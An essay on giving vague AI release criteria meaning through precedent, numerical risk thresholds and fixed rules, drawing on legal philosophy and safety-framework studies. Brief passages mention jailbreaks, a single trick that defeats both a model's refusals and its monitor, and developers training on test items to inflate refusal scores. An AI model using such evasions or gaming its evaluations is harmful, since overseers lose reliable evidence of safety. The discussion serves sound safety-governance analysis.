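Another argument is that people can agree about a case without agreeing on a principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements", and Caputo draws on the idea to discuss AI. For example, one reviewer may worry about how many people could misuse a model, and another about the worst thing a single person could do with it. They may never agree on a definition of "sufficient", but they may still agree that a particular model needs better monitoring.

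Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, denied that a rule's words settle even the clear cases. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts Fuller's example of a truck "in perfect working order" that serves as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought we couldn't know whether a rule against vehicles in the park excluded it without asking what the rule was for. The example shows that a rule's purpose can matter even when its wording seems clear, but not that people need to think about the purpose every time someone drives an ordinary car into the park. Hart thought his sceptical critics exaggerated how much of the law was unclear.

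A list of past verdicts is not enough either. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, describes judges who notice that every "vehicle" in past cases travelled on land, had four wheels and could carry a person. If they treat those features as the test, they will admit helicopters to the park and exclude wheelchairs. To avoid this, they need to know the reasons for the earlier decisions.

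### One formula, many equations

Dray's critics of loose laws might say that a criterion which takes a different form for each system has no content of its own. But physicists do something similar with one of their most successful laws. In his 1969 postscript, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described *f = ma* (force equals mass times acceleration) as a law-sketch or law-schema, because physicists rewrite it for each kind of problem. For a freely falling body it becomes

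*mg = m(d²s/dt²)*

where *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *s* the distance fallen and *t* the time. For a simple pendulum of length *l* at an angle *θ* from the vertical, it becomes

*mg* sin *θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²)*.

Two connected oscillating weights need a pair of equations, and a gyroscope needs something more complicated still.

Students learn to turn *f = ma* into each of these without a further rule. Kuhn noticed that they often understand a textbook chapter but can't do the problems at the end until they see that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. He thought scientists extend their theories in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see a pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then worked out how a solid pendulum swings by treating it as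 many of Galileo's pendulums joined together. Kuhn wrote that solved problems "can replace explicit rules", as quoted in Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript*.

The pendulum equation isn't ad hoc, because physicists can't choose it to fit whatever the pendulum does. They work out how much of gravity's pull acts along the arc, and they use the same *g* as for a falling stone. For small swings, the equation implies that a pendulum one metre long takes about 2.0 seconds to swing there and back. If the pendulum took three seconds, physicists would have to find a mistake or another force.

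Similarly, "sufficiently minimize" could require different safeguards for a hosted model and for one with public weights. The difference is not ad hoc if reviewers hold both models to the same limit on remaining risk. But unlike physics students, reviewers have few solved problems to learn from and no answers to check their own against. A student who uses the wrong pendulum equation soon gets wrong times, whereas a developer that wrongly judges its safeguards sufficient may learn of the mistake only after someone misuses the model. Kuhn's example shows that a criterion can change form without changing content, but each developer still has to show that this holds for its own criterion.

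### Narrowing a norm without losing its purpose

Richardson's method of specifying norms, which defenders of the four principles of medical ethics adopted, includes conditions for legitimately adapting a criterion. He wanted an alternative to two familiar ways of handling moral problems. One is to deduce the answer from a rule, which fails when rules conflict or don't clearly apply. The other is to weigh competing considerations, which can leave nobody able to explain why one outweighed another. Richardson proposed making the norm more specific until it is clear what to do.

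Roughly, anyone who fully complies with a specified norm must also comply with the general norm it specifies. The added clauses must have real content, and each must be relevant to the general norm.

Suppose a developer starts with "release a model only if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". For models on its own servers, it might specify this as "release a model only if expert testers can't get a complete attack plan out of it in 200 hours". These additions bear on the risk of severe harm, whereas a clause about the colour of the company's logo would not. The developer couldn't add "unless a competitor is about to launch a similar product", because that would permit releases that the original norm forbids.

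These conditions still allow more than one reading, since another reviewer could require 2,000 hours of testing and that requirement would be just as relevant. Richardson answered that people should choose the specification that fits best with the other norms and judgements they accept on reflection. This is reasonable advice for one person trying to be consistent, but a developer under pressure to release a model might find that its judgements have shifted in favour of release since last time. To prevent that, past decisions have to carry some weight even when the current reviewers would rather have decided differently.

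### How past decisions limit later ones

Courts can usually avoid following an earlier decision by "distinguishing" it, which means pointing to a relevant difference in the new case. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, held that a court may narrow the earlier rule in this way by adding conditions, but only if the narrower rule still gives the original result in the cases courts have already decided under the earlier rule.

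Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, develop a model in which the reasons for earlier decisions limit later ones. They describe each case by its factors, which are features that favour one side or the other. A court decides for one side and gives some of the factors on that side as its reason, which ranks that reason above all the opposing factors in the case, taken together. Later courts may decide as they like, as long as they don't reverse a ranking set by earlier courts. Horty and Bench-Capon developed the model for judge-made law, but they expect it to apply also where courts use precedents to interpret a statute, which is closer to interpreting a safety criterion.

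Suppose a developer has to decide which of its models need extra safeguards against cyberattacks. One factor favours requiring them:

- *h1*: the model can automate an attack from end to end.

Two mitigating factors favour an exemption:

- *l1*: only a limited group of customers has access.
- *l2*: the model can't act autonomously over long periods.

The developer first considers four models, unrelated to those in the earlier example about refusal rates.

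| Model | Factors present | Decision | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | h1, l1 | safeguards required | h1 | ranks h1 above l1 |
| B | h1, l1 | safeguards required | h1 | no choice, since an exemption would rank l1 above h1 |
| C | h1, l1, l2 | exempt | l2 | ranks l2 above h1 |
| D | h1, l2 | exempt | l2 | no choice, since requiring safeguards would rank h1 above l2 |

The reviewers could have either exempted Model C or required safeguards for it without contradicting an earlier decision. In deciding A, the reviewers ranked automation above limited access, but C also lacks long-range autonomy, which they had not yet compared with automation. Once they exempt C because of *l2*, they can no longer consistently require safeguards for D, because they would have to treat automation as the stronger consideration after treating it as the weaker one in C.

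Reviewers don't need numerical weights for this, and outsiders can use the recorded factors and reasons to check at least some of the comparisons. Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that we should think of courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, rather than as making and modifying rules. He also proves that this account is equivalent to one on which courts modify rules within limits, so people who prefer the language of rules lose nothing by adopting it.

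The result for D depends on the exact reason the reviewers gave for exempting C. If they had cited *l1* and *l2* together, that would rank the pair above automation, but D has only one of the two, so the reviewers could still require safeguards for D. Horty and Bench-Capon observe in a note that a court can leave later courts freer by including more factors in its reason. A developer that wants more freedom in later decisions therefore has an incentive to say that it relied on all the evidence together. That may be an honest description of how it decided, but outsiders can infer much less from it about how the developer will decide on the next model.

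Publishing verdicts without reasons has a similar effect. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the simpler "result model" as a special case of the reason model, in which every factor on the winning side counts as part of the reason. A precedent then settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the same side. D has fewer mitigating factors than C, so an outsider who knew only C's factors and verdict couldn't conclude that D had to be exempt.

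### What precedent needs in order to work

To use this model, a developer has to record the factors in each case. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that judges rarely refer to factors explicitly or state the rule behind a decision, so researchers who studied American trade secrets law had to work out the factors from the decisions, with the help of legal treatises. A developer could save outsiders this work by listing the factors when it makes each determination.

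Reviewers also have to decide whether a factor is present, and the factors can be open-textured too. Reviewers may have to decide whether a model automated an attack "from end to end" if a person had to restart it twice, or whether access is "limited" if 5,000 companies have it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, call decisions on such questions "ascription precedents", as opposed to "preference precedents", which rank one set of factors against another. A developer that has counted 5,000 companies as limited access shouldn't say that 4,000 similar companies are too many when it wants a different verdict.

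A long list of factors makes precedents easier to distinguish. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a model with 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million, so a court can nearly always find some difference between a new case and any earlier one. The paper proposes dividing each case into separate issues. In its trade secrets example, no issue depends on more than five factors, so at most 32 precedents would settle every combination for an issue, and fewer than 150 would settle all the issues. An AI developer that made a dozen determinations a year would still need more than twelve years to reach 150. Publishing its reasons would shorten this, and several developers could pool their cases.

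Reviewers can also introduce a new factor, much as Dray's historian could always add another detail about Louis XIV. But under this model of precedent, relying on a new factor constrains later decisions. If the reviewers exempt an AI model with automation solely because its customers are businesses, they have ranked that factor above automation. They will then have to exempt the next such model too, unless it has another feature that favours safeguards. A developer that uses true reasons selectively can be consistent for a while, but the record of past decisions makes its choices harder to reverse.

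Precedents sometimes conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one earlier case supports the plaintiff and another supports the defendant, so the facts alone don't settle the new case. It models ways to resolve such conflicts based on when each case was decided and by which court. A developer could similarly give its board's decisions priority over a committee's. Letting the newest decision prevail would be riskier, because reviewers could then replace an inconvenient precedent whenever they wanted.

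A developer must still be able to overrule its own decisions. If people misuse model C despite its lack of long-range autonomy, exempting D for the sake of consistency would be absurd. Courts can overrule precedents too, but they have to admit it, which is a useful discipline. A developer that overruled its decision about C would have to say that the decision was a mistake, and reconsider C's exemption as well as D's.

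Past decisions can give a criterion meaning only if someone checks later decisions against them. In court, the losing side's lawyers have a strong incentive to look for inconsistencies. Release decisions usually involve no opposing party, although regulators can do some of this checking in industries such as nuclear power and medical devices. Outsiders who see only a system card may not know enough of the reasoning to judge whether a distinction between cases is justified or merely convenient.

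Reviewers can decide cases consistently and still decide them badly. If lack of long-range autonomy does little to prevent cyberattacks, reviewers who always exempt models on that ground will make the same mistake each time. However, following precedent makes their decisions predictable and lets outsiders identify and criticise the mistake.

### The objection that any decision fits some rule

A deeper worry comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which states the paradox that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule". Saul Kripke gave the best-known version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now calculate that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.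 If so, you should have answered 5. All your past sums fit both functions, so they can't show which one you meant.

A developer can also reinterpret its past decisions to justify a new one. For example, a developer that has required a refusal rate of at least 90% for every model so far may want to pass one that refuses only 82%. It could announce that "sufficient" always meant 90% for models tested before this month and 80% for models tested afterwards. Every earlier decision fits that rule. More precedents wouldn't prevent this, because some rule will fit any finite list of decisions and also permit the next one.

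However, this objection applies equally to exact rules, so it can't be a reason to prefer them to precedents. A sceptic can reinterpret "at least 90%" as easily as "plus", so if the argument shows that past cases never constrain anyone, it shows the same of arithmetic.

Wittgenstein responded that following a rule is a practice. People learn it through training and examples, and they don't need a further interpretation at every step. Kripke read him as saying that we credit people with understanding addition when their answers agree with ours often enough, and correct them when they don't. On either reading, other people who have learned to add rule out "quus" by rejecting 5 as the answer.

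Horty and Bench-Capon's model of precedent also depends on people to check the factors that reviewers cite. None of its formal conditions would stop a reviewer from listing "tested after this month" as a mitigating factor. Other people have to object that the date of a test doesn't make an AI model any safer, and they need to understand the subject well enough to judge whether a supposed factor matters.

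The objection still has some force because agreement about "sufficient" is much weaker than agreement about addition. Two competent reviewers can honestly extend the same precedents in different directions, whereas nobody honestly adds by the quus rule. Caputo's account of judging allows for such disagreement. When several readings fit the earlier cases equally well, judges choose among them by considering justice, policy or principle. Their choice becomes a precedent, so the disagreement need not recur in the next case. But where the practice is young and its members have trained on few common examples, a checker may often be unable to tell whether a reviewer has distorted the rule or extended it fairly.

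### Collections of cases for AI policy

Researchers have tried to give AI systems something like case law, though mostly to guide what chatbots say rather than to decide which models are safe to release. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a collection of cases to complement the written principles, or "constitutions", that some developers use in training. OpenAI funded the project through a grant programme on democratic input to AI.

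Researchers began with legal advice and collected 33 questions that people might put to a chatbot, many from Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of reply were appropriate, from a refusal to a detailed answer citing particular laws, and what would change their minds. For the game company, the experts wanted to know where it operated, what data it collected and whether children played its games.

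The researchers then used GPT-4, a language model, to write variations along these dimensions. In one version the company's advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company. The researchers planned to have members of the public judge the replies to each version and improve the cases, so that a chatbot could use the results as precedents. The experts' dimensions work roughly like factors in the legal model. But the public's ratings record how appropriate or harmful people find a reply, not which dimension decided their judgment.

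In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past cases help people and language models make decisions that match a group's judgement. They studied three Reddit communities, whose members decided which comments to remove, and two demographic groups, whose members rated how toxic posts were. The people and models made some decisions using written guidelines. For the others, a program retrieved similar past cases, and the person or model picked out those that should count as precedents.

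In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's judgement significantly more often. Accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and by 21 to 33 points when language models did. These gains appeared only when the precedents were binding, meaning that the chosen precedents' verdicts determined the new decision. When people looked at the precedents and then decided for themselves, the improvement was not significant in any group. If the same is true of safety reviewers, it won't be enough for a developer to consult its earlier determinations and then use its own judgement.

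Later projects have moved back towards written policies and use cases to improve them. In the workshops behind *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024), experts made assumptions about how their suggestions would change a model's behaviour, but couldn't test them on a model that followed the policy. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes a way for groups of experts to draft a policy, try it on example scenarios and revise it when the model does something they didn't want. A scenario can expose an unclear sentence before the policy comes into use, but it doesn't bind anyone who interprets the policy later.

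*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows from how courts interpret statutes. It finds that the principles in AI constitutions are often too vague to comply with meaningfully and sometimes conflict, and that different models may apply the same principles differently. It proposes interpretive guidance and refined rules, which have shown some early promise in making models' judgements more uniform.

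Caputo sees more potential in combining principles with cases. A model given only the word "fair" will fill in its meaning from its training data, in ways its developers may find hard to predict. If the model also has a set of fair decisions to follow, its developers have at least chosen the examples. Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024, before the researchers had trained a model on their case collection. He has since begun working with them, so his optimism is partly that of a collaborator.

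This approach would be harder to apply to release decisions than to chatbot replies. Moderators can consult a large number of past comments, many of them similar, whereas a developer releases comparatively few models and each may be more capable than the last. Chen and Zhang could also score a decision by comparing it with the group's own decision. For a release decision, though, agreement with earlier reviewers shows only that the criterion has kept its meaning, and the developer still needs separate evidence that the safeguards work.

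## The view that criteria should be fixed in advance as rules and numbers

If a developer writes down the passing results before it tests a model, it can rely less on its past decisions. Suppose it announces in January that it will release its next model only if it refuses at least 90% of dangerous requests in a named test. If the model scores 87% in June, nobody has to interpret a word like "sufficient", and a journalist or regulator can tell whether the developer kept its word.

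A company that sets its criteria in advance also commits itself before it has much to lose by being strict. When it chooses a cut-off of 90% in January, it doesn't know whether that will block a product. By June it knows, and customers may be waiting. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that a limit chosen beforehand may prevent this.

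### What twelve developers have committed to

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded 12 safety frameworks to find out how much developers have fixed in advance. Their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers the companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and did so. The researchers adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards and security, and governance. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. The researchers graded only what the frameworks contained, not system cards or what the companies do in practice.

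Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from its competitors would score 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by using commitments that others have already published. (The study assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced.)

Scores were especially low on criteria that required numbers. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Some companies quantify the harm they want to prevent, such as xAI, which specifies more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none states what probability of that harm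 it would accept.

Most companies also used non-committal phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its promise. They allow that loose wording may suit a company still learning how to manage new risks. But it is a problem for outsiders who want to hold the company to account, as lawmakers increasingly do. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which makes exact promises more useful to the public and riskier for the companies.

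Specific promises make failures easier to see. Reporters noticed when xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results, released Grok 4 without a model card. Numbers also make it easier to see when a company weakens its policy. Google DeepMind's framework once described a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version drops the number and refers only to acceleration from "historical rates".

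The same example shows a weakness in the argument from commitment. A company can rewrite its own rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, although it explained its reasons at length. A rule can bind a company under commercial pressure only if the company can't change it alone, or at least can't change it quickly and quietly.

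### How exact the grading was

The study's own criteria also need interpretation. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven broad criteria, graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues thought that broad criteria such as "robustness" don't specify which practices would satisfy them, so they wrote a checklist for each of their own criteria. But a grader still has to decide whether a company has "partially" addressed a matter, which earns 25%, or "moderately" addressed it, which earns 50%. This difference is large given that the median company scores 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree.

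One researcher gave the first scores under three of the headings, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, checking that the reasons were sound and that similar passages from different companies had received similar scores. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This should catch careless mistakes, but the reviewers were not independent graders, because they had read their colleagues' scores and reasons. The account of the method does not include how often the researchers agreed before discussing a score, so it is hard to know whether another team using the same checklists would also arrive at 18%.

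For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, a reason, a suggested improvement and the passages they relied on. A critic can therefore dispute individual judgements.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance counted half as much as each of the other headings, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 32%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. For example, the best score a company could reach by copying its competitors is 54% in the abstract but 51% in the conclusion.

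None of this weakens the main finding much. Seeing that a framework contains no numerical target for its safeguards takes little judgement, and a different grader would probably notice the same gap. But a difference of one or two points between companies means very little.

### The comparison with nuclear power

Some critics want developers to quantify the danger itself. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks as they stood in early 2025. They object that no framework states how much residual risk (the risk that remains after all safeguards) the company would accept, or describes a process for estimating that risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay in a series that does not claim to speak for the whole institute.

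The critics contrast this with nuclear power. To run a plant legally, operators must understand its mechanisms well enough, and build in enough redundant protections, that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. Engineers in such industries assume that they have probably missed something. The critics argue that AI developers instead rely on somebody noticing a concrete problem in time. They add that NASA and others often publish their estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which they would halt.

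Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish the total risk it expects to cause, the reliability of its safeguards, the chance that its tests miss a dangerous capability, and the most residual risk it would tolerate. They also want it to explain how it arrived at each figure. They think even an order-of-magnitude guess at the risk from dangers nobody has thought of is better than no estimate, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different implications from a 0.2% chance. They answer the objection that critics would attack the numbers by saying that inviting such criticism is largely the point. They expect honestly reported numbers to show that developers should stop. People who expect much lower numbers could also support publication, because both sides would then have specific figures to argue about.

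Their comparison with nuclear power contains no nuclear figures, but Koessler and colleagues supply some. In the UK, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the industry uses the principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators typically satisfy this when the cost of reducing the risk further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

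So nuclear regulators keep their verbal standards and use numbers to reduce the range of cases in which anyone has to interpret them. A developer could treat "sufficiently minimize" in the same way, by announcing that a refusal rate below 80% always fails and that reviewers will judge higher rates case by case. Outsiders could then rule out some verdicts, though they still couldn't predict every one.

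### How "extremely improbable" became one in a billion

Aviation regulators turned a vague phrase into a number. Airworthiness rules have required that a failure which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which on its own is about as open to interpretation as "sufficiently minimize". Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration in 1988, which Koessler and colleagues cite, set the limit for such failures at one in a billion per flight-hour.

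Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains where the number came from. Historically, aircraft had a serious accident from operational or airframe-related causes about once in every million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

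(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The accident rate came from records, but deciding that the old rate was good enough for new aircraft was a policy choice that data couldn't settle. The guidance also calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. A number can be useful even if part of its derivation is a convention, as long as everyone uses the same one.

Engineers calculate the result because confirming it by flying an aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. They know from tests and years of service how often individual parts fail, and they work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, for example, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation depends on the systems being independent. If both use the same power supply, one fault could disable them together.

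AI developers lack most of what makes numerical safety criteria possible. They have no long record of catastrophic accidents from which to estimate a starting rate. They can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request in a test, but attackers look for whatever the test left out, a problem engineers don't face when they estimate how often a hydraulic pump fails. Developers also can't safely multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to get a combined rate, because a trick that gets past a model's refusals may also get past its monitor.

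Aviation has a similar difficulty with software, the aircraft component that most resembles an AI model. Nobody knows how to estimate reliably how often programming mistakes will cause a catastrophe, so regulators don't ask manufacturers to show that they will do so less than once in a billion hours, the well-known limit. Instead, regulators require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would be more serious.

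A limit on risk also needs a unit and a scope. Aviation regulators count flight-hours and nuclear regulators count reactor-years, but AI has no agreed equivalent. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit allows about the same total risk, although the number is more than three times as high. Readers could easily misjudge which of two AI developers had the stricter limit if one published a limit per model and the other published a limit per year for all its models.

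### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use numerical estimates of risk without relying on them too heavily. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and a capability threshold as a level of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. Risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself, but evaluators can measure what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate how many people it will harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

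A company would first choose a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, an account of how a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

With invented figures, the calculation could go as follows. A company decides that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its risk model assumes that a group will seriously attempt such an attack with the model's help once in ten years, and that one in five groups that manage to produce the pathogen will go on to cause that many deaths. If the model raises a group's chance of producing the pathogen by *x*, then

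0.1 × *x* × 0.2 = 0.001,

so *x* is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The company now has a number for "significant" uplift, and it can explain the number to anyone who asks. Critics can dispute the assumption about one attempt in ten years rather than arguing about what "significant" means.

However, the result depends heavily on that assumption. If a group will make an attempt every year, the limit on uplift falls to half a percentage point. The model discussed earlier raised beginners' success at a risky laboratory protocol from 10% to 14%, an uplift of four percentage points. If that protocol is a fair stand-in for making the pathogen, the uplift is just under the limit on the first assumption and eight times the limit on the second.

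The proposal would also help companies compare risks across fields. Companies currently set thresholds for hacking, biology and other dangers separately, and a "High" capability in one field may involve far more risk than a "High" capability in another. If a company measured these dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it could set its thresholds at comparable levels of risk and spend its safety budget accordingly. Risk estimates alone could provide much of this benefit, as the paper points out, but a threshold makes it harder to produce an estimate and then ignore it.

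A company could also compare its risk estimate for a new model with the risk threshold itself, which is how most other industries use risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues support this as an additional check, but until estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to "inform" decisions, not determine them. For example, a model that exceeds the threshold might trigger more tests or a report to the board. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it leaves the company some of the discretion that a rule was meant to remove. The company could keep a capability threshold that looks too lax by its own estimates, because it distrusts the estimates or because the capability is very beneficial. If the company published its estimates, outsiders could at least ask why.

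Somebody also has to choose the acceptable level of risk. Other industries have set limits by looking at the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving, by copying one another, or by comparing costs and benefits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make this choice for AI, but at present companies make it implicitly whenever they release a model.

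### What it costs to write a rule

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Drafters settle most of a rule's content in advance, so a rule usually costs more to write than a standard but less to use. A rule therefore costs less overall if enough similar cases come up.

Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and then 1 hour for each case, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and then 20 hours for each case. For *n* cases, the rule needs 1,000 + *n* hours and the standard needs 100 + 20*n*. The two totals are equal when 19*n* = 900, or at about 47 cases.

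| Situation | Cost of rules | Cost of a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 1,010 | 300 |
| 47 cases | 1,047 | 1,040 |
| 48 cases | 1,048 | 1,060 |
| 50 cases under one rule | 1,050 | 1,100 |
| 50 cases over five model generations, with a new rule for each | 5,050 | 1,100 |

The last row shows the difficulty for AI. A rule written for chatbots may be of little use for agents, so the company has to write another. Over five generations of ten cases each, the rules take more than four times as many hours as the standard. Writing new rules would take less time than using the standard only if every generation had at least 52 cases. But the company may not need to start again each time. If it could keep its testing procedure and change only the cut-off, at 50 hours per change, the total over five generations would be 1,250 hours, not much more than for the standard.

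The number of cases also depends on whose uses of the criterion are counted. Kaplow included people who consult a law to decide how to behave, as well as the courts that enforce it. Similarly, a regulator, customer or critic who tries to work out whether a model passes is applying the safety criterion. If ten outsiders do this for each of a developer's ten determinations, people apply the criterion 110 times. A rule then takes 1,110 hours of work and a standard takes 2,300. But the developer has to write the rule, while outsiders do most of the work of interpreting the standard, so a developer may prefer a standard even when a rule would take less work overall.

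If past decisions bind later ones, a standard takes less work to apply as decisions accumulate. Kaplow noted that a precedent can turn a standard into something close to a rule. His argument therefore suggests that people should not keep working out the same answer, but it doesn't favour exact wording in every case. The calculation above leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which could matter far more than the hours spent on drafting when a criterion concerns thousands of deaths.

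### Rules that cover too much or too little

Fixed rules, such as compute thresholds, can restrict harmless systems and let dangerous ones through. The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Some models above this threshold may be harmless, while a smaller model designed for biology could be dangerous. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only to identify models that need a closer look. Mistakes are less serious when a rule triggers an inspection than when it decides whether a company may release a model.

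Capability thresholds can also be too strict or too lenient. Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold will be too strict if the company considers only what a model could do and ignores how likely that is to happen. Attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences. Collman and colleagues point out that several abilities might each be enough to help someone engineer a pathogen. A model could have practical knowledge of biology, be very good at learning new skills, or be able to plan a long project and delegate the work. A threshold that mentions only knowledge of biology would miss the other two, whereas the criterion "sufficiently minimize the risk" covers all three.

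Kaplow answered this sort of objection by arguing that people often compare a simple rule with a complex standard, although drafters can also write complex rules. A developer could require a 95% refusal rate for models open to the public and 85% for models that only vetted customers can use, and add further conditions for agents. Such a rule resembles the ever more detailed law in Dray's Louis XIV example, except that the developer adds the conditions before it knows which models they will help.

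But Hart's point about drafters' ignorance of future facts applies to complex rules too. Developers will have to accept some wrong verdicts, and whether that is a good bargain depends on how well people would decide without the rule. A cut-off that gets 8 models in 100 wrong is worse than careful reviewers who get 5 wrong, but better than reviewers under pressure who get 15 wrong. (This treats all mistakes as equally bad. Blocking a harmless model usually does much less damage than releasing one that helps to cause a catastrophe.)

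### Weak estimates and gamed targets

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that risk estimates are poor. Past incidents provide little data, and researchers don't have a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

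A weak estimate can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a company's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If its experts put the chance somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the estimate doesn't settle whether the model passes. But if they put it between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the model fails even on the most optimistic figure. This supports the view of Collman and colleagues that developers should publish numbers despite the uncertainty, provided that they also publish the range, since a single figure would make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

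A company that knows the limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different parts of the question to different assessors. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate how much the model helps with the idea, with acquiring the pathogen, with growing it, with preparing it for use and with releasing it. None of them would know the total, so each would find it harder to aim for a convenient answer. However, the method doesn't remove a bias they all share. If the risk is the product of five probabilities and each assessor puts theirs 20% too low, the combined estimate is about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Regulators would still have to check the estimates or make their own.

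Companies can also aim at test scores. A developer that needs a 90% refusal rate could train its model on requests like those in the test, which would raise the score without making the model much safer against other harmful requests. Developers can make this harder by letting an outside body choose new requests for each test and keep them secret. The rule would then fix the cut-off and how requests are chosen, but not the requests themselves.

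Stelling and colleagues gave credit for written commitments in their study of 12 frameworks, and they warn that public grading of this kind may lead companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five they consider the leading developers. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies. It could also be that companies with weaker models can promise more because they are under less pressure to do what they promised.

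The risk that developers will game exact criteria is a weaker argument for vague standards than it first appears, because a developer can reinterpret a vague standard without manipulating a test. To get around an exact criterion, the developer has to do something that an investigator might find, such as training on the test questions.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, suggests that lawmakers start with high-level principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. Regulators should closely watch how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific as people learn which safety practices work. The paper recommends this approach because the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, many safety practices are new, and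 developers are currently in the best position to improve them. An exact rule written too early could soon be out of date, and it could encourage developers to tick boxes instead of reducing risk.

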